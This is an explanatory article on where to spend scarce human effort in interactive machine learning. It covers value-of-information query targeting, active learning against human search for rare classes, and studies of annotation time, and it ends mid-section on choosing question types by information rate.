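# Where to spend scarce human effort in interactive machine learning

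## What it means to spend human effort well in a learning system

Interactive machine learning is training in which a person gives input repeatedly while a system learns, and each responds to the other. More commonly, people label a large collection of examples before a program learns from it. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) describes the interactive process as a loop: the learner uses past observations to choose what to request next, gets an answer, updates its model and chooses again. The aim is to learn from far fewer answers. Labelling in bulk is expensive. ImageNet, a collection of roughly 15 million labelled images dating from 2009, occupied 48,940 online workers in 167 countries for more than two years. Few projects can buy that much help, and they can get much less when it has to come from teachers, doctors or engineers. A person or a procedure then has to decide which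 requests are most worth a skilled person's time.

### A tutoring game

Suppose a game teaches fractions and shows a teacher-written hint when a student gets stuck. The student then solves the puzzle or gives up. The game records which hints work and shows the better ones more often. Occasionally, it also sends a teacher a request for a new hint at a particular sticking point. The teacher writes one, students see it, the records change, and the next request is for a different sticking point.

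*Better Education Through Improved Reinforcement Learning* (Mandel, 2017) treats choosing content for a new student as a problem of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. *Where to Add Actions in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers the people who add new actions, such as hints, to a learning system. They can invent hints that no program would find by searching through all possible sentences, but they may well waste effort on places in the game that hardly matter.

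A state is the situation a system is in when it must act. In the game, it is the puzzle and the student's latest wrong answer. The policy is the rule by which the game picks a hint in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the system can expect from there onward under a given policy. If each solved puzzle counts as 1 and students stuck at this point typically go on to solve three more, the value is 3. A query is one request for human input, and the budget is the limit on that input, counted in queries, minutes or interventions. The targeting rule determines where the next piece of effort goes.

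Teachers can help the game in several ways. They can label, for example by marking a wrong answer as a slip in arithmetic or a misunderstanding of denominators. They can advise on which existing hint suits a state, correct the game by replacing a hint it was about to show, or state a preference between two hints. They can also write a new hint, which in reinforcement learning counts as a new action. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, whereas a person who picks one item out of four and labels it can convey up to three. Only a new hint expands what the game can do, which matters when every existing hint for a puzzle is bad and even a perfect choice among them would leave the student stuck.

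### Gain per minute

How much a query is worth depends on how often the state occurs, on the chance that help changes what the system does there, on how much better things then go, and on the human time it takes:

gain per minute = (visits × chance of improvement × size of improvement) ÷ minutes of human time

The chance of improvement matters because a teacher may write a hint that works no better than the old one. The game then keeps showing the old hint, and the teacher's effort has achieved nothing.

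The numbers in the next example are invented. State A is the opening puzzle, which every student sees and which already has a fairly good hint. State B is a puzzle in the middle of the game with a mediocre hint. State C is an out-of-the-way puzzle that two students reach each week, and its hint is useless. The size of improvement is the increase in the share of students who solve the puzzle.

| State | Visits a week | Chance of improvement | Size of improvement | Minutes | Extra puzzles solved a week | Extra puzzles per minute |
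|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| B | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| C | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 | 1.62 | 0.32 |

A teacher who chooses by traffic writes for A, while one who chooses by the size of the gap writes for C. A conscientious teacher reading through the game would probably also choose C, because its bad hint is so glaring. B has the highest full product, even though it takes twice as long as either of the others.

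Ranking queries by gain per minute is a simplification. With exactly five minutes left, there is no time for B, and A is the best choice. Finding the best whole set of queries is a hard combinatorial problem. In *Selective Data Acquisition for Machine Learning*, Attenberg, Melville and colleagues describe the usual approach, which is to take the most promising query, learn from the answer, and score everything again. They note that this often works well in practice but doesn't guarantee the best set.

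### The same idea in decision theory

In decision theory, the value of information is the most a decision maker would pay to learn something before choosing. It is zero if no possible answer would change the choice. A new hint is, strictly speaking, an option and not a piece of information, but the same logic applies, so a hint is worth only what it adds to the best hint already there.

Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007), in *Selective Supervision*, turned the idea into a rule for deciding which voice messages a person should listen to and label. Write J for the expected cost of all the classifier's mistakes as things stand, J(x) for that cost once message x has a label, and C(x) for the price of the label. Then

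value of labelling x = (J − J(x)) − C(x)

Nobody knows the label in advance, so the program computes J(x) for each possible label and averages the results, weighting each by the classifier's current probability for that label. It requests a label for the message with the highest score and can stop when that score falls below zero. The cost of mistakes depends on how many times people will use the classifier, which plays the same role as the number of visits. In tests on voice messages, the rule gave a lower total cost than choosing messages at random or by uncertainty.

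Kapoor and colleagues subtract the cost of a query from its benefit, while the tutoring formula divides the benefit by the cost. Attenberg and colleagues also divide. They multiply the probability of each possible answer by its usefulness to the model, sum over the answers, and divide by the cost to get the query's expected utility. Division is enough to rank queries under a fixed budget. Subtraction also shows when to stop, provided that solved puzzles and teachers' minutes can be measured in the same unit. Suppose the school in the invented example counts a teacher's minute as worth 1.5 of those extra puzzles. State B then nets 20 − 15 = 5, while A nets −1.5 and C about −5.9, so the teacher should write a hint for B and then stop.

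Later work kept the rule and changed what counts as cost. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) covers robots that ask people which of several behaviours they prefer. The cost of a question can include the time it takes to answer and the number of similar questions the person has already seen, and the robot stops asking once no remaining question is worth its cost. *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) applies the test to each decision a system makes while in use. One model predicts the right answer from the case alone, another predicts what the person would say, and a third predicts the right answer from the case and the person's response together. The system consults the person only when it expects higher utility with their response than without it. Their response can help even if it is wrong, as long as it is informative.

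### What the product leaves out

The tutoring formula treats states as independent, but they affect one another. A better hint at puzzle 3 sends more students on to puzzle 4, which changes the visit counts there. Measuring the size of improvement in value, which includes the puzzles a student solves later, accounts for some of this, but it can still mislead. Mandel and colleagues warn against always adding the action that most improves overall performance right away, because that rule never opens a path that improves performance only after further additions along it. Their score, Expected Local Improvement, is based on how much a state itself could gain.

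Help given in one state can also be useful in others. A clear explanation of common denominators may be useful in thirty states, and Mandel and colleagues let people add an action to other states if they think it fits. Accounting for this is less of a problem with classifiers, because Kapoor and colleagues' calculation adds up expected mistakes over all the messages, including those that nobody labels.

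A teacher's hints may get better with practice or worse with fatigue. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* that traditional work on active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which examples people label, assumes a single annotator who knows every answer, never tires and charges the same for every question. Real annotators make mistakes, balk at hard questions and take longer over some than others. Both the chance that their input improves the system and the minutes it takes therefore change as the work goes on.

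All of these problems can be patched. A harder problem is that the system has to estimate the four numbers, and with bad estimates a correct formula can perform worse than a crude rule. Attenberg and colleagues point out that the estimates usually rest on data from an earlier round of selective querying, which may be quite unlike the cases the system will meet, and that in the worst case the estimates can be arbitrarily wrong.

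### Random, frequent, uncertain

The crudest rule is to choose states at random. This wastes time in proportion to the number of unimportant states, so in a game with thousands of states like C, those states would take up nearly all of a teacher's week. But random choice needs no estimates and has no systematic blind spot. In the invented example, picking one of the three states at random yields 9.2 extra puzzles on average, while always picking the busiest state yields 6.

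The frequency rule can do worse than chance outside invented examples too. In 2017 Mandel and colleagues tested a version that picks states in proportion to past visits. In Riverswim, a standard test problem with a chain of six states, it earned less than random selection because it kept returning to busy states where no improvement was possible. In the Large Action Task, with 13 states and 220 possible actions in each, it beat random selection because hardly any state was near its best, so there was nearly always an improvement left to find. Targeting by traffic therefore depends on the busy states still having room for improvement. In a real game, that seems unlikely after the first few months, because teachers will have worked on those states first.

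Uncertainty sampling queries the case the model is least sure about. Measures of uncertainty include 1 minus the probability of the model's top answer, the gap between the probabilities of its top two answers, and entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over many answers. These measures rank cases identically when there are only two possible answers, but they can disagree when there are more. For example, a model split 0.5 to 0.5 between two diagnoses is less certain by the gap than a model split 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 among three, but more certain by the other two measures.

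The rule of choosing the most uncertain cases takes little computation, is easy to program and often works well. When all mistakes cost the same and all labels cost the same, the calculation by Kapoor and colleagues also favours these cases, which lie nearest the boundary between classes. When they made mistakes on one class ten times as costly, the best queries shifted towards cases likely to belong to that class. Attenberg and colleagues list other problems with the rule, including its tendency to pick outliers, which have uncertain predictions but resemble nothing the model will later have to classify. Dividing uncertainty by labelling time does not fix this, because uncertainty per minute need not track benefit per minute.

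Asking people does not remove every kind of uncertainty. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues trained a classifier to sort words into positive and negative, and their selection rule avoids words such as "table", where the uncertainty comes mostly from noise in people's answers. The problem is worse in the hint game. State C has the least data, so the estimate of how well its hint works is the least certain. A teacher cannot improve that estimate by writing another hint, because the data comes from students playing the game. Uncertainty can be a reason to request a label, but Mandel and colleagues conclude that when a system's estimates for its existing actions in some state are uncertain, it should hold off requesting new actions there until those estimates improve.

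### Who does the choosing

The choice can lie with the person, with the system, or with both.

According to Mandel and colleagues, domain experts have typically decided both what new content to add and where to add it. They think this asks too much, because the expert would need to know the subject, understand machine learning and digest large quantities of data. But a teacher can see that a puzzle will confuse people before any student reaches it, while every rule that Mandel and colleagues tested could pick only states the system had already visited.

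Robotics makes the same division between human-gated methods, where a person watches and decides when to intervene, and robot-gated methods, where the system decides when to call for help. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that human-gated methods demand continuous monitoring and do not scale to several robots, and that robot-gated methods typically have no explicit way to keep to a strict budget. The attention a person spends watching is the monitoring cost, which can be large and belongs in the denominator whether or not any help follows. If the teacher in the invented example finds state B by watching students play for an hour, the hint takes 70 minutes in total and returns 0.29 extra puzzles per minute, less than a hint for state C would have returned if the teacher had written it straight away.

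Mixed arrangements are meant to combine the game's data with the teacher's judgement. The game could shortlist ten states for the teacher to choose from, or it could choose a state itself and let the teacher overrule it. With a shortlist, the time the teacher spends reading it also counts as human effort.

### What a fair test needs

A targeting rule should have to beat a random baseline that uses the same amount of human effort and the same kind of question. In the *Beyond Labels* experiments, a classifier trained on plain word labels needed more than 2,000 answers to reach 75% accuracy when the words were chosen at random, and about 1,300 when the algorithm chose them. When each question instead offered four words, from which the annotator picked and labelled the most positive or most negative, the classifier needed roughly 700 answers with random sets and about 500 with chosen sets. Anyone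 comparing the 500 with the 2,000 would credit the targeting with a gain that came mostly from a better kind of question.

The comparison should also hold human time equal, which counting queries does not do. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that having people pick from ten words rather than three reduced error more per query but less per second.

The hardest requirement to meet is testing with real people. Mandel and colleagues used a simulated expert, a program that stands in for the human, because it is cheap and allows well-controlled comparisons. They averaged their results over 1,000 runs, which would be impractical with human teachers. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues used some human data, drawing simulated answers from real people's ratings and measuring response times on recruited participants. They still assumed that each answer is independent of earlier ones, and they concede that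 fatigue and context may break this assumption. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) reports both a simulation and a user study for robots that choose questions by weighing their own uncertainty against the person's. Unlike a simulated expert, the study's participants could report how easy the questions were, and they judged them easier than those from earlier methods.

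## Finding rare examples: people searching against algorithms asking

In the fractions game, a puzzle that only two students reached each week was a poor use of a teacher's time, but other systems exist purely to catch rare cases. Advertisers don't want their banners beside hate speech, even if only one page in a hundred thousand contains it, and a filter needs examples of such pages before it can learn to detect them. Attenberg and Provost studied this problem at AdSafe Media, which rated web pages for advertisers, in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009). The final version appeared in 2010 as *Why label when you can search?* Depending on the category, objectionable pages could be as rare as one in 10,000 or one in 10 million. Even at one in 1,000, a person labelling pages at random would have to read about 30,000 to find 30 objectionable ones.

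Active learning is supposed to save people from this kind of reading. Attenberg and Provost compared it with what they called guided learning, in which people look for the examples themselves. A worker gets a description of the class and uses a search engine and their own knowledge of the subject to find pages that fit it.

### Why the algorithm asks about the wrong pages

Uncertainty sampling selects the cases nearest the model's decision boundary, so it works only if that boundary is in roughly the right place. A classifier trained on a few hundred pages, all harmless, gives every page a low probability of being hate speech, even the pages that are. The pages with the least certain predictions are mostly odd harmless ones. Labeling them teaches the model a little more about harmless pages, but the next batch is no more likely to contain hate speech. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (Hartford,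 Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2020) attributes this failure to a standard classifier's inability to be uncertain about a class it has never observed.

Even after a few bad pages have been found, a classifier can miss other kinds. One of AdSafe's categories covered guns, ammunition and bombs, and a classifier that has learned to recognise gun shops may label a page about explosives harmless with high confidence. Attenberg and Provost saw this pattern in a collection of newsgroup posts, where science posts were the rare class. Uncertainty sampling did well at first, then stopped improving for a long stretch. They tracked where each remaining science post stood in the model's ranking and found groups scattered throughout the list, which hardly moved as new labels were added. The algorithm reached these groups only after it had used up many uncertain but uninformative posts.

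They also tried a method designed for unbalanced classes. It trains a committee of models and selects the cases on which they disagree for people to label, with extra weight on the rare class. With few exceptions, it got stuck in the same way, because none of the models had learned much about the rare class either.

An earlier paper, *Learning on the Border* (2007), had claimed nearly the opposite, that active learning can solve class imbalance by giving the learner a more even mix of classes. Hartford and colleagues accept that choosing borderline examples has this effect when the imbalance is moderate. But they say that when the imbalance is extreme, the method may use up its whole budget before it finds a single rare case. The two results are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on how rare the class is.

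### Half from each class

Attenberg and Provost tested guided learning on six collections of text: two of web pages that AdSafe had labelled for adult content and weapons, three from a public web directory, and the newsgroup posts. The collections had between 20 and 200 negatives for each positive. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

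In these experiments, a program simulated the human searchers by drawing half of each batch at random from examples already labeled positive and half from those already labeled negative. Guided learning improved much faster than uncertainty sampling, even though the program didn't select for informative examples. On the newsgroup posts, guided learning reached an AUC in the high 0.90s with considerably fewer examples.

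To see how the gap depends on rarity, they removed positives from one of the directory collections to create imbalances from 5:1 to 10,000:1. Uncertainty sampling got worse as the positives became rarer. At 10,000:1, neither it nor random sampling reliably found even one positive in 10,000 draws. Guided learning was at a disadvantage here because the simulated searcher soon ran out of positives, whereas the web has plenty of examples of almost anything.

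A real searcher gets a biased sample of the hate speech on the web, because search engines return the popular and obvious pages first. Attenberg and Provost thought this bias could either improve the training examples or leave out whole groups of pages. *Guided Feature Labeling for Budget-Sensitive Learning Under Extreme Class Imbalance* (Attenberg, Melville and Provost, 2010) reports that the published version of the study included a check against examples gathered by people, and that the resulting models behaved similarly.

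### What a search may cost

Searching usually takes more effort than labelling, so which is better depends on their relative prices. Attenberg and Provost set the price of a label at 1 and varied the price of a found example from 0.5 to 16. On the newsgroup posts, with about 80 negatives to each positive, searching gave better performance for the money until a found example cost about 8 times as much as a label. Above that price, labelling was better.

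That figure probably understates the value of search. Half of the "found" examples were negatives, and the simulation counted the full search effort for each, even though at 80:1 almost any page picked at random is a negative. Attenberg and Provost note that guided learning would take roughly half the effort if finding negatives took none. The break-even point for finding a positive would then be closer to the effort of 16 labels.

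In their experience with online crowd workers, finding a page by search took about as much effort as labelling two, at least for the first several hundred pages, though the effort may rise once the easy pages have been found. Searching could even take less effort than labelling, since thinking of a clear case and finding it can be quicker than reading a borderline page carefully.

The break-even point for searching depends on more than the degree of imbalance. Attenberg, Melville and Provost worked with 35,000 web pages, some with adult content, at the same 80:1 imbalance as the newsgroup posts. Searching still beat uncertainty sampling when finding a page took as much effort as 8 labels. They also simulated people who supply telltale words instead of whole pages. When each word took as much effort as 2 labels, this did about as well as page searches at 8 labels each. For some categories,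 then, an expert may contribute more in ten minutes by listing words than by hunting for pages.

### What one known example is worth

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) offers a theory to go with these results. It distinguishes two oracles, or idealised sources of human answers. With the Label oracle, the algorithm picks a case and the person classifies it. With the Search oracle, the algorithm presents all the classifiers that fit the answers so far, and the person returns a case that they all get wrong, or reports that there is none. An editor who spots a blatant miss in what a hate-speech filter lets through is acting roughly as a Search oracle.

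In their main example, each case is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the positives fill one unbroken interval. The learner may misclassify at most a share ε of cases, say ε = 0.001. If the interval is only slightly wider than 0.001, it could be in any of nearly 1,000 separate places, and each negative label rules out only about one of them. In the worst case, the learner therefore needs on the order of 1/ε = 1,000 labels just to find a positive.

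Now suppose someone supplies one positive point, at 0.4. The left end of the interval must lie between 0 and 0.4, and the right end between 0.4 and 1. The learner asks about 0.2. If the answer is positive, the left end is below 0.2, and otherwise it is between 0.2 and 0.4, so either answer halves the range. Ten such questions shrink the range by a factor of 1,024, and ten more do the same on the right. The two ranges started with a total length of 1, so the part still in doubt has length 1/1,024, just under 0.001.

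The number of labels now grows with log(1/ε) rather than 1/ε. One search and 20 labels replace about 1,000 labels, so the search would be worthwhile even if it took as much effort as several hundred labels. It saves labels only because positives are rare. If positives filled a fifth of the line, it would take five random questions on average to find one, and there would be little reason to search.

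Rare categories tend to form several separate clusters, as the newsgroup posts did. The theory covers a version of this in which the positives fill k intervals. The algorithm, LARCH, starts with the simplest rule, that everything is negative, and requests a counterexample. Once it has one, it moves to rules with a single interval, uses labels to locate the interval's ends, and requests another counterexample. Each counterexample can justify a more complicated rule, and each search that finds none halves the error the algorithm allows. For a target error of ε, LARCH needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, or about 13 for three intervals at ε = 0.001. The remaining work is labeling, and the theory assumes labels are usually easier to get.

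The Search oracle is more dependable than any person, though, because it returns nothing only when there is nothing to find. If a moderator looks for ten minutes and finds nothing, that is weak evidence that nothing is there, yet LARCH uses empty search results to decide when to stop.

### Switching as the model improves

Searching is most useful at the start, and labels become more useful once the model has a reasonable decision boundary to refine. Attenberg and Provost therefore tried a hybrid that starts with guided learning, estimates the accuracy gained per additional unit of cost, and switches permanently to uncertainty sampling when that rate falls below a threshold. On the newsgroup posts, at the break-even price of 8, the hybrid reached an AUC in the high 0.90s at far lower cost than either method alone. AdSafe also combined the two methods in its production system.

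Lin, Mausam and Weld (2018) found in *Active Learning with Unbalanced Classes & Example-Generation Queries* that the estimates behind the threshold can be so wrong that the switch comes far too early or far too late. They replaced the single switch with a rule that can go back and forth between methods, based on what each method costs per positive example.

Crowd workers earned $0.03 for labelling an example and $0.15 for finding or writing a positive one, prices chosen to give about the same hourly wage. If 2% of the unlabelled examples are positive, labelling at random costs $1.50 per positive, ten times as much as asking a worker to find or write one. The two methods cost the same when 20% are positive. But an algorithm that selects examples well gets more positives per label than random selection, and its yield changes as the model improves, so nobody can work out in advance which method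 is better.

Lin and colleagues treated this as a bandit problem, where a program must choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and learns about each only by trying it. Before every batch of 50 examples, their program computes for each method

score = estimated cost per positive − √(log N ÷ n)

where N is the number of batches so far and n is the number obtained by that method. It picks the method with the lowest score. The subtracted term is large for a method that it has seldom tried, which stops it from abandoning labelling for ever after a bad start. Negatives are nearly free. For each positive that workers supply, the program adds three random unlabelled examples and simply assumes they are negative.

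On news headlines with 999 negatives to each positive, the program switched strategies twice. It began by asking people for labels because these took little effort, switched to asking people for positive examples when labelling turned up almost none, and returned to labelling once the classifier could find some positives itself.

For the main comparison, crowd workers actually searched for and found 1,000 headlines on each of four topics. The test covered class imbalances from 1:1 to 999:1, with a budget of $100 for each. Uncertainty sampling alone did well when the classes were balanced and learned nothing at the highest imbalances. The bandit rule was the most robust overall. According to the paper's results section, it beat Attenberg and Provost's hybrid by an average of 14.3 F1 points, though the abstract gives that figure as a maximum. F1, measured here over the whole course of spending,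 combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positives that the classifier flags.

Two ideas for using people failed in the same study. One was to have workers check the examples that the classifier already labeled positive. Early in training, this found fewer positives than uncertainty sampling did, presumably because the classifier was still poor at recognizing them. The other was to pay workers $0.10 to turn a positive sentence into a negative one with minimal edits, in the hope that such near misses would be especially instructive. This was not the best choice at any level of imbalance.

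### Easy finds and misleading scores

The bandit rule counts positives and treats them all as equally good. Lin and colleagues call this an important weakness, since the examples that people find or write may be quite unlike those the classifier will be used on. In *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied how such examples affect both a classifier and the estimate of its quality.

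Their study at Amazon simulated a person who labels 200 customer reviews in batches of ten, starting with no labels. Five data scientists who knew the reviews supplied the search terms, such as "page turner" for books and "Oscar" for films and television. In the basic version, the simulated person searched only until there were two positive examples. The table gives F1 after 200 labels.

| What the classifier had to recognise | Share of positives | Random sampling, no search | With search at the start | Uncertainty sampling, no search | With search at the start |
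|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified purchase | 78% | 0.881 | 0.882 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Five-star review | 62% | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| Book | 25% | 0.829 | 0.840 | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| Film or television | 6% | 0.258 | 0.345 | 0.667 | 0.718 |

Search made a real difference only for the rarest class, and even there the choice between random and uncertainty sampling mattered far more than search did. At 6% prevalence, uncertainty sampling worked quite well without search, which fits the view that it fails only when the class is much rarer. When the person instead kept searching as long as positives made up less than a quarter of the labels, the score for random sampling on the film and television task rose to about 0.6.

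The data scientists' search terms also did at least as well as the idealised search that Attenberg and Provost simulated, which returned equal numbers of positives and negatives. Levonian and colleagues therefore suggest that the original results may have understated what real searchers can do.

The side effect is that estimates of the classifier's quality can be biased. Without a separate test set, the program has to estimate this from the labels it already has, usually by cross-validation, which holds back a few labelled examples at a time, trains on the rest and checks the predictions. This method assumes that the labelled examples resemble the rest of the data. Search tends to turn up clear cases, on which almost any classifier does well, and in the two product-category tasks the early estimates were too high. Uncertainty sampling collects hard cases, and after 200 labels the estimates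 were more than 0.1 too low on the three more common classes.

Someone may give up on a working classifier if its estimated performance is too low, or stop labelling too soon if the estimate is too high. Levonian and colleagues tried picking two of every ten reviews at random and estimating performance from those alone. This reduced the bias but made the estimates vary more, because they were based on fewer labels. People therefore have to spend some of their time labelling cases that do little to improve the model, in order to measure how well it performs.

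Attenberg and Provost describe a worse version of the problem. Companies often reduce the imbalance by first selecting only pages that contain suspicious phrases. If the test pages were filtered the same way, testing cannot reveal the bad pages that the filter missed.

### Choosing from a map of the data

A search engine helps people who can say what they are looking for. Another way to let people choose examples is to show them the whole collection. In *Comparing Visual-Interactive Labeling with Active Learning*, Bernard, Hutter and colleagues built a display that shows every unlabelled item as a cross on a flat map, with similar items close together. A person picks a cross, labels the item, and sees the map update with the classifier's new predictions. Unlike most work on guided learning, this study tested real people. It compared the results of 16 experts, who chose what to label, with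 those of 16 active-learning strategies.

Overall, the people did about as well as the algorithms, and they could beat active learning in some settings, such as when the map separated the classes well. It also helped to colour the items by predicted class or outline each class, so that people could see the classifier's current predictions. A rare class that forms no visible cluster would presumably be as hard for a person to spot on such a map as it is for an algorithm to find.

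*Active, but Visual, Learning*, a blogger's commentary on the experiment, says the display has an advantage mainly at the very beginning, when active learning has no useful model yet and a person can label several items at once.

Bernard, Zeppelzauer and colleagues (2018), in *Towards User-Centered Active Learning Algorithms*, then asked what the participants had been doing right. They wrote ten of the observed habits as procedures and ran them on four data sets without any people. Habits that depend only on the layout of the data, such as starting with dense areas or the centres of clusters, worked well early on and eased the cold start. Later, habits that use the classifier's predictions, such as picking items where two classes overlap, worked better, and some could outperform existing active-learning strategies. So people did have good instincts about what to label at the start, but a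 program can copy a fair part of them.

### Letting a program do the searching

Programs can also do some of the searching. Hartford and colleagues wanted examples of each sense of a word. Online, "bass" refers to the fish orders of magnitude less often than to music. Their method starts with one dictionary example sentence for each sense. A language model turns every sentence into a list of numbers, so that similar uses of the word are close together. The program then picks sentences close to the dictionary example for people to label, so people don't have to search for them. Once it has found a sense, it switches to uncertainty sampling. It stops looking for a sense when, based on the labels, the sense is very probably too rare to be worth finding.

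In *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2022) used a related idea to make the search practical for collections with billions of items. Their program limits the search to the nearest neighbours of the examples that people have already labelled.

Both methods start from a known example and look for similar ones, so they are least likely to help with cases of the rare class that resemble nothing known so far, such as hate speech in a new code. Language models can now also write examples on request at very little cost, which removes the need to search, but the concern that Lin and colleagues raise about examples from crowd workers applies here too. Invented hate speech may differ from what people actually post, so a classifier that does well on it may still miss real hate speech.

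This leaves people a narrower job than the searching AdSafe paid for. They have to notice each new kind of bad page and supply its first example, and label a random sample of real pages to check the result. Attenberg and Provost had already proposed steering human searchers away from cases the model recognises and towards parts of the category nobody has explored. That advice looks better now than it did in 2009, because programs can collect the near neighbours of any example.

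## Annotation time: when fewer questions do not mean less work

Attenberg and Provost assumed that every label took the same effort when they compared labelling with searching. This was normal practice. Baldridge and Palmer (2009) explain in *How well does active learning actually work?* that most studies of active learning simulated the annotator with existing labels, and that collections of labelled data seldom record how long each label took.

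In a hypothetical case, a classifier needs 100 labels to reach the required accuracy if cases are chosen at random, but only 60 if a targeting rule chooses them. At one minute each, the random labels take 100 minutes. If the targeted labels take two minutes each, they take 120 minutes, so the rule saves 40% of the labels but adds 20 minutes of work. A rule that saves a share s of the labels saves time only if each label takes less than 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as long as a random one. For a 40% saving, the limit is about 1.67 times as long, or one minute and 40 seconds per label in this example.

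Chosen cases may well be slow to annotate, because people often struggle with the same long or ambiguous items that a model is unsure about, and are more likely to get them wrong. Baldridge and Palmer point out that an informative example probably takes longer to annotate early in a project than after the annotator has seen many others.

### Two linguists and a Mayan language

Baldridge and Palmer tested this by measuring annotation time. Linguists who document endangered languages label each morpheme, the smallest meaningful part of a word, with its grammatical role. Few people are trained to do this, and they usually work through each text from beginning to end. The experiment used 32 texts in Uspanteko, a Mayan language, and two annotators, both experienced field linguists. The expert had worked extensively on Uspanteko and was a native speaker of a closely related language. The non-expert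 had never worked on the language and relied on a dictionary.

The program chose clauses in text order, at random, or by uncertainty, which it measured as the average entropy per morpheme. For half of the batches, it also showed the labels the classifier ranked as most likely. This gave six conditions for each annotator. In every round, the annotator labelled ten clauses under each condition, so that growing experience helped all six about equally. The program then retrained the classifiers. Both annotators completed 56 rounds, and the program recorded the exact time they spent on each clause.

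The table compares the classifiers' average error over the first 12,500 seconds (about three and a half hours) of labelling in each condition. It converts Baldridge and Palmer's percentage comparisons to a single scale, where 100 is the error when the non-expert worked in text order without suggestions.

| How the program chose clauses | Expert alone | Expert with suggestions | Non-expert alone | Non-expert with suggestions |
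|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text order | 84.0 | 78.7 | 100 | 89.8 |
| Random | 76.6 | 75.2 | 86.5 | 81.4 |
| Most uncertain | 72.1 | 71.8 | 80.8 | 88.8 |

Most of the gain came from no longer labelling clauses in text order, which takes no algorithm. Without suggestions, random selection cut the expert's figure by 7.4 points, and uncertainty sampling cut it by another 4.5. For the non-expert, the reductions were 13.5 and a further 5.7 points. Neighbouring clauses tend to be alike, so someone who labels them in order spends a lot of time on near-repeats.

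The expert did best with clauses chosen by uncertainty sampling and hardly needed the suggestions. Suggestions helped the non-expert with random clauses but hurt him with uncertain ones, where he did worse than with random clauses and no suggestions. Baldridge and Palmer describe random selection with suggestions as his best condition, but in their own figures uncertainty sampling without suggestions is marginally ahead. So the non-expert could benefit from difficult clauses, but not when they came with suggestions, because uncertainty sampling selects the clauses for which the classifier has the least certain predictions.

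Baldridge and Palmer suspect that he trusted the classifier too much. That may be right, but his labels on uncertain clauses matched the original annotations about 60% of the time, with or without suggestions. He may instead have lost time weighing up poor suggestions, or made mistakes that confirmed the classifier's errors.

Both annotators made more errors on uncertain clauses, matching the original annotations on about 60% of morphemes, compared with 68% to 74% for random clauses. Some of these mismatches were improvements. The expert had revised her analysis of the language since the original project, and she marked Spanish loanwords with a new label that the scoring always counted as wrong. She used it for 8.65% of her morphemes and the non-expert for under 1%, so the scores probably understate the expert's advantage over the non-expert. With only one person at each level, though, the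 experiment can't separate the effect of expertise from that of personal working habits.

The measure of effort also changed which annotator ranked higher. The expert averaged 4.1 seconds per morpheme and the non-expert 8.0. When effort was counted in morphemes, the non-expert appeared to do better with randomly selected clauses and suggestions than the expert did with clauses chosen by uncertainty sampling and no suggestions. When effort was measured in time, the expert was clearly ahead. Counting whole clauses is even cruder than counting morphemes, because uncertainty sampling tends to pick long clauses. In a simulation on the same language, uncertainty sampling reduced error by 7.9% relative to random selection when Baldridge and Palmer counted clauses, but by 4.6% when they counted morphemes.

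Machine help could still make up for a lot of missing expertise. Over those three and a half hours, the non-expert who had randomly selected clauses and machine suggestions did slightly better than the expert who worked the traditional way, in text order and without suggestions.

### Predicting the cost of an answer

The obvious remedy is to choose examples by benefit per minute, but the program then has to predict how long each one will take to annotate. Settles, Craven and Friedland studied this problem in *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs* (2008). Baldridge and Palmer summarise the results as showing that annotation times varied between examples and between annotators, and that taking them into account could make active learning more effective. How to learn to predict these times was still poorly understood.

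Active learning can save annotation time. In *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008) report that it took 77% fewer hours than random selection to label parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. But they estimated those hours with a model of annotation cost. The accuracy target was also high, at 96.5%, and at that level a random sample may consist mostly of words the tagger already handles. The result is compatible with the smaller gains on Uspanteko, where the classifiers were still at an early stage.

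Baldridge and Palmer suggest having several people label for the same project, so that the system can compare their speed and accuracy and send fewer difficult cases to anyone who struggles with them. They suspect that handling differences between annotators may matter more than inventing better selection rules. Their experiment gives this some support, since one change of settings hardly affected the expert but undid much of the non-expert's progress.

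### Ranking words against the clock

Another approach is to ask a different kind of question. In the word-sentiment experiments by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, picking and labelling one word out of four took far fewer answers than labelling words one at a time. They also tried ranking, in which the annotator orders the words from most to least positive and marks where the positive ones end. Ranking four words this way has 120 possible answers, compared with eight for picking and labelling one.

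To learn from a ranking, the program needs a model of how people respond. It represents each word as a point in a space, and the classifier is a boundary through that space. On several sets of published ratings, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that people's scores rise roughly in a straight line with a word's distance from the boundary. They add random noise to this score. If s is a word's distance from the boundary, multiplied by a factor that is larger when people's judgements are less noisy, then

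chance of picking a word as most positive = exp(s) ÷ (sum of exp(s) over all the words shown)

The model treats a ranking as a series of picks, first the top word and then the best of those left. For three words with s equal to 2, 1 and 0, the chances of being picked first are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the chance of all three being ranked in the expected order is just under a half. Each answer therefore shifts the program's estimate of the boundary without being treated as exact.

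The program then chooses the type of question and the number of words with the highest information rate:

information rate = expected information from the answer ÷ expected seconds to answer

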